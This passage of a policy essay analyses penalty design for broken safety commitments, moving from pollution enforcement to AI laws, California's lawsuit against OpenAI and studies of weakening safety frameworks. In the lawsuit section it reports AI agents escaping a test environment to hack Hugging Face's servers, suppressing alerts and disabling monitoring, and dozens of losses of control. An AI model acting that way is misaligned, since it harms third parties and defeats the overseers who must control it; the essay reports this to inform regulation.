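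Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest could get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator and the plants, and concluded that an inspection the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

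These findings are evidence against laws that would replace an inspector's judgment with random selection. But the experiment changed only the number and choice of inspections, and left the penalties to the regulator. In the working-paper version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that regulation imposed most of its costs on extremely polluting plants, and that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group. Moderately polluting plants therefore had little to fear from an extra visit. Random visits might have done more if moderate violations had carried a certain and substantial fine, though nobody has tested this in Gujarat. The threefold estimate also comes from a simulation, not a direct comparison in the field.

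The Gujarat regulator could target its visits because it had some idea which plants were dirty. Targeting is less useful where violations leave no visible trace. It can also leave groups of firms unwatched. New York City's regulator, for example, reviewed only employers that had posted a hiring audit. A law can limit both problems by requiring random inspections of all firms at a low rate and letting officials spend the rest of the inspection budget on firms they suspect.

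### California's mandatory $3,000

California has tried to take discretion out of setting penalties. Sewage plants and other facilities that discharge into its rivers must test their own water and report the results. Since 2000, a serious violation of the discharge limits has carried a mandatory minimum penalty of $3,000. The minimum also applies to minor violations by a plant that commits four or more in six months. Regional water boards can ask for more but are not supposed to ask for less. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, used records from 2000 to 2014 for 228 sewage plants to match each violation with any penalty that followed.

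Polluters themselves reported 95 percent of recorded violations, so detection was hardly a problem. But of the violations from 2000 to 2002 that were subject to the minimum penalty, only 42 percent were penalized within four years. When the boards imposed a penalty, it averaged $3,280, close to the minimum. For violations from 2006 to 2011, the average was almost the same, at $3,211, but the chance of a penalty had doubled. The minimum largely determined how much a plant would pay, and the boards now used their discretion to decide whether to penalize it.

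The boards used that discretion unevenly. Among otherwise similar plants with similar violations, those in counties with an average household income above $57,000 were about 16 percentage points more likely to receive a penalty. Kang and Silveira suggest that officials were reflecting local wishes, because richer residents tend to place a higher value on clean water. People living downstream of plants in poorer counties may consider the difference unfair.

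In 2005 California introduced a computer system to track violations, which staff had previously entered by hand from paper reports, and in 2006 it set up a statewide enforcement office to support the regional boards. The average penalty per violation, counting violations that drew none, rose by 95 percent to $2,669, and this didn't require a new statute or a larger fine. Violations subject to the minimum penalty fell from an average of 1.39 per plant each quarter in 2002–2005 to 1.10 in 2009–2014. Droughts and new equipment could explain some of the improvement, but compliance was still better after Kang and Silveira adjusted for these and other differences. The new system made violations easier to pursue, which in the inspection game is one of the few changes that reduce breaches when officials have discretion.

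Kang and Silveira also estimated what would happen if the state limited discretion further. In their model, each plant decides how much care to take, and the regulator treats imposing penalties as a burden. Their central estimates, which have wide confidence intervals, are as follows.

| Change to the penalties | Violations | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same penalty schedule for every plant | Down 6 percent | Up 1 percent |
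| Same amount for each of a plant's violations, however many it commits | Down 6 percent | Up 16 percent |
| Strict regulator who values clean water highly everywhere and finds penalties cheap to impose | Down 51 percent | Up 77 percent |

On these figures, a uniform schedule is only slightly worse than one tailored to each plant, which could have achieved the same 6 percent fall with penalties 2.5 percent lower. The stronger objection to uniformity is that violations would rise at large plants and at others where regulators consider them especially harmful, and fall elsewhere. Charging the same amount for every violation costs more. Penalties would have to rise by 10 percent to hold violations at their original level, because the regulator could no longer be lenient on a plant's first violation and charge heavily for its tenth.

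Kang and Silveira present these results as support for discretion, but the regulator in their model has an unusual kind of discretion. She sets a separate penalty schedule for each plant before the plant decides how careful to be, and then keeps to it, so the model has no commitment problem. The model shows the value of detailed penalties, adjusted to the plant's size and number of violations, which a government could publish in advance. It provides no evidence that officials do better by choosing the amount after the breach.

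The strict regulator in the table's last row suggests how large the risk of leaving the penalty to the regulator could be. If all of the boards' leniency came from corruption or lack of effort, rather than from local conditions, it would account for about half of all violations. Kang and Silveira call this an upper bound and warn that it rests on extreme assumptions. Even a tenth of it would nearly match the effect of a uniform schedule on violations.

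### A known fine with an unknown burden

Fixing a fine in advance doesn't determine the total harm it does to a firm. Galle and Mungan's *Predictable Punishments* (2020) opens with a young man who pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property in exchange for 30 hours of community service. Everyone in the courtroom thought he was a citizen, but he wasn't, and 15 years later the plea led to his arrest and deportation proceedings. A company can similarly lose customers, and that loss may be several times the fine, although Galle and Mungan cite evidence that this isn't always true for environmental offenses.

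Suppose two companies would each gain $4 million from a breach and face a 20 percent chance of a $10 million fine. One sells to the public and would lose another $40 million in business if a court found against it. The other sells to a few industrial buyers who wouldn't care. The consumer company's expected loss from a breach is $10 million, which exceeds the gain, so it complies. The industrial supplier's expected loss is only $2 million, so it breaches. Each company knows how its customers would react, but the regulator may not.

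A regulator with discretion could in principle correct for this by charging the supplier more, but she would need to know how customers would react, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate its likely losses. Sometimes no correction is possible. If $20 million were the right total burden, the court would have to pay the consumer company $20 million for breaking the law. Galle and Mungan therefore recommend punishments whose burden varies less from one offender to the next. They think fines are usually best for companies, since a dollar is worth about the same to one firm as to another. They also favor taxing risky behavior before it causes harm, when possible.

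Their analysis weakens the common argument that penalties should be fixed because firms need certainty. An unpredictable fine deters at least as well as a certain one with the same average, because cautious boards dislike gambles. But uncertainty becomes a problem when the company can predict its burden better than the regulator can. A large firm with experienced lawyers may know that cases with a $15 million cap usually settle for $1 million, while a newcomer assumes it could be fined the full amount. A published schedule gives both firms the same information.

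A fixed fine can also be worse than no stated fine. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late picking up their children. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and now felt they were buying a service. Another is that they hadn't known how the center might react if they were late too often, and they inferred from the fine that the worst consequence was $3.

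Both explanations could apply to companies. Some sponsors of clinical trials presumably report their results only because the law requires it. If the FDA began charging a small, predictable fee for missing results, a finance department might compare it with the cost of filing. A hospital that valued secrecy could have treated the original $300 a day as a fee for it. But day-care parents are individuals who personally know the teacher they inconvenience, and they paid far less than an hour of babysitting would have cost. The experiment shows the danger of setting a fixed fine below the offender's gain, but it doesn't suggest that parents would have come late if the fine had been $300.

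### Fixed sums, schedules, formulas and floors

Suppose an inspector catches one breach in ten, and a firm saves $50,000 by filing a report late, $2 million by skipping a promised test and $30 million by hiding a serious incident. To deter each breach, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain. The table compares four ways of writing such a penalty.

| Design | Late report | Skipped test | Hidden incident |
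|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine needed to deter* | *Over $0.5 million* | *Over $20 million* | *Over $300 million* |
| Fixed sum | $21 million | $21 million | $21 million |
| Schedule by severity | $0.6 million | $21 million | $310 million |
| Formula (11 times the gain) | $0.55 million | $22 million | $330 million |
| Floor with room to go higher | $0.6 million or more | $0.6 million or more | $0.6 million or more |

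The fixed sum is the easiest penalty to write and the hardest for firms to argue their way out of. But $21 million is far too much for the late report and far too little for the hidden incident. Few officials would demand it for a missed deadline, so in practice the late report might carry no penalty. A single sum works best for a duty that firms can break in only one way, such as publishing a document by a certain date.

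A schedule sets larger penalties for more serious breaches, so a firm that has already committed a small breach still has a reason not to commit a larger one. But legislators have to foresee the kinds of breach and estimate how large a penalty each deserves. They also have to define the grades precisely, because if "serious" is a matter of opinion, an official who can't lower the fine can still reclassify the breach. California's water rules avoid this by relying on laboratory measurements. A violation is serious if the discharge is 20 or 40 percent above the limit, depending on the pollutant.

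If a formula bases the penalty on the firm's gain, the legislature doesn't have to guess the amounts, but the regulator has to prove the gain, usually from the firm's own accounts. A share of turnover is much easier to establish, but it doesn't vary with the breach. At one percent of turnover, a $5 billion company pays $50 million whether it filed a report late or hid an incident. A formula could apply a different percentage of turnover to each grade of breach.

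A floor limits discretion where the commitment problem makes it dangerous, since officials can raise the penalty but can't bargain it down. In principle, they can still respond to facts that legislators didn't foresee, but California's experience suggests that they won't do so very often. The boards there had a detailed method for setting penalties above the minimum, which took account of intent, past violations, the firm's gain and its ability to pay, yet the average penalty stayed close to $3,000. If the floor in the table also became the usual penalty, it would deter only the late report.

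The most promising design is a schedule that sets a minimum penalty for each grade of breach and lets officials seek more in unusually bad cases. The FDA's unused daily fine and California's first years with its mandatory minimum both suggest that many breaches would still go unpunished unless the law also governed the decision to bring a case. The law could require the agency to impose the minimum within a set time or explain publicly why it hasn't, and give it enough staff to comply. Officials would still choose which firms get extra inspections, where the evidence from Gujarat suggests their judgment is most useful. This design assumes that inspectors can tell whether a firm has committed a breach. If they often can't, a high minimum that officials can't reduce will also fall on firms that kept their promises.

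## What do AI laws now charge for a broken safety commitment?

A developer that breaks its own safety framework can owe California up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, a breach of the AI Act can cost it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalty limits close to California's. All three laws cap the penalty and leave the actual amount to a court or regulator, so a developer can't tell from the law exactly what it would owe for breaking a commitment.

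The caps are small relative to what the largest developers earn. In August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. That figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a full year. At that rate, a company takes in about $76,000 a minute.

| Regime | Who can act | Maximum | Time to earn it at $40 billion a year | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
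| California's SB 53 | Attorney General, by suing | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney General, by suing | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 or 39 minutes | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
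| White House accord | Nobody | None | None | Signed September 2026 |

Axios later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 in seven and a half minutes. The law's penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the smallest of those would take in the same amount in about 17 hours.

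### Four ways to break California's law

The penalty clause of the California Business and Professions Code covers four violations: failing to follow a framework, failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false statement that the law prohibits, and failing to report a safety incident. Each carries a maximum penalty of $1 million.

According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, the ban on false statements covers a large developer's statements about its compliance with its framework but excuses reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that broke its framework and then claimed to have followed it might therefore commit two violations. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance." If a court rejected OpenAI's reading of the framework, the company could still argue that it had made an honest mistake about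 ambiguous wording. Nolan (2026) put the potential fines in the millions of dollars, which assumes that the state could prove more than one violation.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings. The penalty clause has no daily rate, so the maximum penalty is the same for filing a report a day late as for never filing it. Any difference in the penalty depends on how severe a judge considers the violation.

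Lawyers also disagree about what a developer has to report. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceptively bypasses its developer's controls outside of testing and significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a broader summary, which counts model behavior that merely risks a loss of control. OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control to California. If each were reportable and OpenAI had failed to report it, the maximum penalty would be at least $80 million. On the narrower reading, OpenAI would owe nothing for losses of control that hurt nobody and happened during tests.

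The statute's text better supports the narrower reading, which fits The Next Web's report that the Hugging Face attack triggered no disclosure rule. But the testing exception covers less than the blog's summary suggests. It applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, so a lawyer could dispute whether it covers deception that arose in a test of something else.

The state also has no routine way to find out whether a developer is following its framework. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue, but according to Regulatory Oversight she can win only a court order and her legal fees. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. California could copy that system,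 but 30 percent of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk her career.

### New York's smaller caps and Illinois's audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the caps fell to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

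New York's higher penalties for later violations resemble Harrington's scheme for getting more compliance from small fines, but New York raises only the maximum penalty, not the chance of an inspection. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year would take in the difference between the two maximums in 26 minutes.

Ziosi names Illinois alongside New York as a state with a framework inspired by SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which could raise the chance of detecting a violation rather than the size of the penalty. If audits raised the chance of a $1 million penalty from 5 percent to 50 percent, the expected penalty would rise from $50,000 to $500,000, which a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in in under seven minutes. Such a developer could care far more about customers or investors seeing a critical audit. How critical the audits are will depend partly on who chooses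 and pays the auditors. New York City lets employers choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools, and the audits they published looked suspiciously good.

### Three percent of turnover

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, if it finds that they broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission does not have to win a lawsuit first, but a company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or change its fine. California's penalty clause does not require intent or negligence when a company departs from its framework.

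The EU caps the fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so a growing company's cap is lower than 3% of its current annual revenue. A developer that took in $20 billion last year and now earns at an annual rate of $40 billion would face a maximum fine of $600 million, rather than $1.2 billion.

Suppose a developer gains $40 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. In California, it would still be $39 million ahead after paying the maximum fine for one violation, even if the state were certain to catch it. The Commission's maximum fine of $1.2 billion would offset the gain, on average, if the developer had a 3.3 percent chance of paying it. But the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what amount would be proportionate. If it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine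 would have to be 33 percent to offset the gain.

The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce their most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, completed in July 2025, turns these duties into more detailed commitments, including writing and following a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign.

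A signatory that breaks the code doesn't automatically owe a fine, because the Commission still has to show that the company broke the Act. But the signatory loses an easy defense, since companies can use the code to show that they comply. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify how much they should change the fine or in which direction. A signatory might pay less because it volunteered for closer supervision, or more because it broke its word. A published discount would be easier for a developer to weigh when deciding whether to sign.

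Article 101 also allows fines, under the same cap, for companies that refuse to hand over documents, supply misleading information or deny the Commission access to a model. These fines help when hiding a violation would otherwise cost a company less than admitting it. SB 53's penalty clause lists four violations, and none of them covers a company that gives investigators unhelpful answers.

### An accord without a penalty

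In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. According to NDTV Profit, they promised internal controls and outside auditors. NPR describes the agreement as nonbinding, so a company that never hired an auditor would owe no penalty under it.

Other laws can still penalize a company that misleads people about whether it is keeping a voluntary promise. A signatory could be sued for deception if it told customers that auditors had approved its controls when no auditor had seen them. California is now making a similar argument about OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models safely.

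### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates the subpoena to October. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

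The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and of letting its agents enter other people's systems. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers a large part of the public and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value.

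Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies," which he uses to show that its public assurances were misleading. Such a failure may not violate SB 53, because an internal policy is not necessarily part of the published framework. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because courts can treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta may also have chosen this older law because it offers more remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a civil penalty, whereas he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works.

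OpenAI has admitted some of the underlying facts. On July 21, it announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, the Associated Press reported. According to NPR, it also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

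The claims that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI misled people and that its conduct is a public nuisance remain allegations, and IBTimes UK reported that no court had ruled on them. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But IBTimes UK points out that the losses of control OpenAI reported to the state aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

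The dispute over the subpoenas is about how much OpenAI has revealed. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the reports the company had published on the attack and said it had notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI could have published a great deal about one attack while telling the state little about other incidents.

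Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own publications. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that voluntary disclosures are risky. California could reassure them by publishing a penalty discount for self-reported incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause mentions only severity.

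Pusateri also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Bonta may have good reasons to begin with OpenAI, but a competitor can't tell from this case whether it would face a similar suit.

The state also has a financial reason to hesitate before suing. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a future Attorney General might be more cautious.

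### From $400,000 to $5 billion

The complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI would earn that in about two seconds at $40 billion a year. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The table shows three possibilities, assuming the court charges the full sum to each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

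| One violation for each... | Violations | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent alleged to have attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Customer who read a misleading assurance (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

Per-violation penalties have added up to very large totals in California courts. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company's many brochures and other communications produced about 240,000 violations.

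The maximum penalty under SB 53 depends just as much on how violations are counted. A developer that sold a model for 200 days without the safeguards in its framework would face a maximum of $1 million if the whole period counted as one violation, or $200 million if each day counted as a separate one. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, even the larger sum is less than two days' revenue.

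A court order could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. If a judge required new safeguards that delayed a model by four weeks, and OpenAI expected the model to bring in $100 million a week, the delay would cost $400 million in revenue, as much as 400 maximum penalties under SB 53. The cost of the state's demand for OpenAI's profits is harder to estimate, because the court would have to work out how much of the profit came from unsafe testing.

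Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and naming the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, including suicides, but Florida also accuses OpenAI of marketing a product it knew was unsafe. A coalition of 15 states has demanded more information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

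California may also have leverage through a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with Bonta in 2025, when he allowed it to restructure. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting, says that the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. A promise negotiated with one company can be more specific than a duty that must suit a whole industry.

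### The case for low caps

Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably object that its penalty was never meant to secure compliance by itself. Ziosi describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma": legislating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for writing better rules later. On this view, a large penalty would be premature, because nobody yet knows which safeguards work or how often an honest developer will break a framework by accident. Two contributors to Ziosi's report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which would benefit from low penalties, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

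From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must begin yearly reports too, according to ZwillGen. Legislators could use them to see which incidents are common and set penalties accordingly.

But a developer with a serious incident is in the same position as the leaky chemical company, and a $1 million penalty may not be enough to make it report. If developers report only harmless incidents, the state's own reports will make the technology look safer than it is, and legislators may conclude that they don't need stronger rules. Even a law meant only to gather evidence needs a penalty large enough to deter firms from withholding it. California could keep a low cap on penalties for other departures from a framework and charge far more for concealing an incident.

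A second defense of the low cap is that bad publicity adds to the fine, but the anonymity of SB 53's yearly incident reports shields companies from that publicity. The reports will also combine incidents from different companies, so a customer who reads about a serious failure may not know which developer to avoid. Anonymity may, however, encourage companies to report honestly. OpenAI did get bad publicity when its 80 losses of control became national news, but the public learned that number from a lawsuit, not from SB 53's reports.

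The third defense, that other laws add to the sanction, is stronger after November. OpenAI could pay far more under the Unfair Competition Law than SB 53 allows for any single violation. Even so, ARI's paper quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that it "does a little, not enough." The Unfair Competition Law allows a larger sanction, but a less predictable one, because a court will decide years later what to count and how much to charge. Its ban on deception depends on what a company has told the public, so a developer can reduce its risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them.

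## Do firms promise less when broken promises are penalised?

A developer that writes its own safety framework can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. It can drop a commitment or soften the wording, for example by changing "we will" to "we may." California's SB 53 penalizes developers for departing from their frameworks but lets them choose and later rewrite most of the contents, so they have an incentive to promise less whenever they revise them.

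### A strong promise and a weak one

Suppose a developer is choosing between two promises. The strong promise is that outside experts will finish twelve named tests at least 30 days before the developer releases any model. The weak promise is to test its models "as appropriate." The strong promise is worth $3 million in goodwill from customers, officials and job applicants, and the weak one is worth $1 million. Keeping the strong promise costs $1 million, and even a developer that tries will miss the deadline for one model in ten. The regulator penalizes half of all breaches of the strong promise, but nobody could prove a breach of the weak one. The table shows the developer's average gain per model from each choice.

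| Choice | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $10 million | Fine of $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the strong promise and ignore it | **$2.5 million** | −$2 million | −$17 million |
| Make the strong promise and try to keep it | $1.95 million | **$1.5 million** | $0 |
| Make the weak promise | $1 million | $1 million | **$1 million** |

With a fine of $1 million, the developer does best by making the strong promise and ignoring it. With a fine between about $2.2 million and $20 million, it does best by making the strong promise and trying to keep it. Above $20 million, it does best by making the weak promise instead, because the occasional missed deadline is too expensive. On these figures, SB 53's cap of $1 million is too low to make firms either promise less or keep their promises.

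The range of useful fines depends on how often firms that try to keep a promise still fail. If the developer missed the deadline for 40 percent of its models despite trying, only a fine between $3.3 million and $5 million would get it to make the promise and try to keep it. If it missed the deadline for more than half, no fine would. Careful firms will therefore make ambitious promises under large penalties only when they can be fairly sure of keeping them.

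Vaguer promises aren't always a loss. If a developer never intended to run the twelve tests it promised, a fine that makes it withdraw the promise leaves the public better informed and no less safe. The fine does harm when it deters a developer that would have run the tests from committing to them, and the developer then skips them the first time a launch runs late.

### Promises that a firm can't rewrite alone

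Regulators in other fields have dealt with this problem by taking control of what the commitments say. In European competition law, a company under investigation can offer commitments to settle the case. The European Commission invites comments from rivals and customers, can press for changes, and then adopts a decision that makes the final version binding, without having to prove that the company broke competition law. If the company later breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its yearly turnover.

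Microsoft made such a commitment in December 2009. The Commission had accused it of harming other browsers by bundling Internet Explorer with Windows, and Microsoft agreed to show European users a screen for choosing a browser. Rivals had complained that an earlier draft listed the browsers in a fixed order, and the final version listed them in random order. Microsoft had good reason to accept precise terms, since the Commission had fined it nearly €1.7 billion in an earlier case and could have fined it again.

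In May 2011, the browser choice screen stopped appearing on some computers with an updated version of Windows 7. It was missing for 14 months, and about 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The Commission had relied on the company's own compliance reports and hadn't arranged for anyone else to check, although anyone could have discovered the breach by setting up one of the affected computers. In March 2013, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, the first time it had fined a company for breaking a commitment of this kind. The fine was about 1 percent of Microsoft's turnover, or a tenth of the maximum.

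The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives its customers. It can sue, however, and many companies settle by accepting an order that typically lasts 20 years and carries a fine if broken. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. The order barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected users' data and required an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years.

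In March 2018, journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The outside assessor, PwC, had found Facebook's privacy controls effective as recently as 2017. The FTC investigated, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The law set a maximum of just over $40,000 per violation but left open how many violations there had been, so the two sides negotiated the total. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it too lenient. Facebook also had to accept stricter terms than before, including that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally certify its compliance every quarter.

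For companies without an order, the FTC's privacy cases have depended largely on what the companies promised in their privacy policies. Critics have long argued that this rewards companies for writing vague policies. Companies under an order don't have that option, because they can't change its terms without the FTC's agreement.

American environmental agencies go further and agree on the penalties in advance. When a factory or a city's sewage system has broken pollution law, the government often settles through a consent decree, a negotiated agreement that a federal judge approves after the public has had a chance to comment. The decree lists what the polluter must do and by when, and usually includes "stipulated penalties" for each day of delay. It might charge $1,000 a day for the first 30 days, $2,500 a day for the next 30 and $5,000 a day after that. A polluter that finished a treatment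 plant 100 days late would then owe $305,000, an amount it could have calculated before the deadline. The government usually keeps the right to waive these penalties.

A polluter accepts such terms because a court could impose a worse penalty. Under the Clean Water Act, that penalty can exceed $60,000 per day for each violation, or more than $65 million for a single violation that lasted three years. In the Microsoft and Facebook cases, too, the regulator already had a case against the company, and the company made a firm promise in order to settle it. This kind of leverage works only on companies that a regulator has already caught.

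The closest equivalent in AI is OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's Attorney General, who could have opposed the company's planned restructuring. Developers faced no such pressure when they wrote their safety frameworks. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates the institutional design of developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest, though this is one analyst's judgement.

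### How much the frameworks promise

Much of the vagueness in developers' promises predates any penalty for breaking them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their standards. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

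Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company states no limit, outsiders can't easily show that it has exceeded one, however large the fine.

More specific promises are clearly possible. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent on outside audits, for example, because it promises one every year. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from such companies, but also that companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when they are under less pressure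 to act on them. A developer whose models are far from a dangerous threshold risks little by promising to stop there.

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were vague as well, and they carried no penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

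A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and some have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. The scores also depended on how Wang and colleagues read phrases such as "protecting children." They gave Meta credit for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two scorers working separately disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgments, and Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the wording. If two researchers with the same documents can't agree on whether a company kept a promise, a regulator would struggle to penalise the company for breaking it.

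### How the promises change

A framework can also start out firm and weaken with each revision. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version that he could retrieve of the frameworks of twelve developers, and compared each change with what the developer had published about it. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labeled versions. Zhu followed 710 commitments across twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered any of the following:

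- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the developer will disclose
- what happens as a result

His main measure is the silent revision rate:

silent revision rate = material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify ÷ all material changes

The developer's account might be a list of changes, a blog post or a marked-up copy, known as a redline. The rate has two versions because developers often mention a change without fully describing it. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so every twelve. In its list of changes, it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions would become less frequent. Only the strict rate counts such a change as silent.

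xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rate covers the other eight. Of 392 material changes in those revisions, 252 were silent by the strict measure, or 64 percent, and 118 by the lenient one, or 30 percent. A reader who relied on the developers' own accounts would therefore have learned what changed, and in which direction, in only about a third of cases.

| Developer and year | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Announced? |
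|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A danger threshold with an example: AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold without the number | Partly: it said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Meta, 2026 | Don't release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Yes |
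| xAI, 2026 | Deploy only models that lie less than half the time on a test called MASK | Deploy models whose risks meet a standard with no number | No account published |

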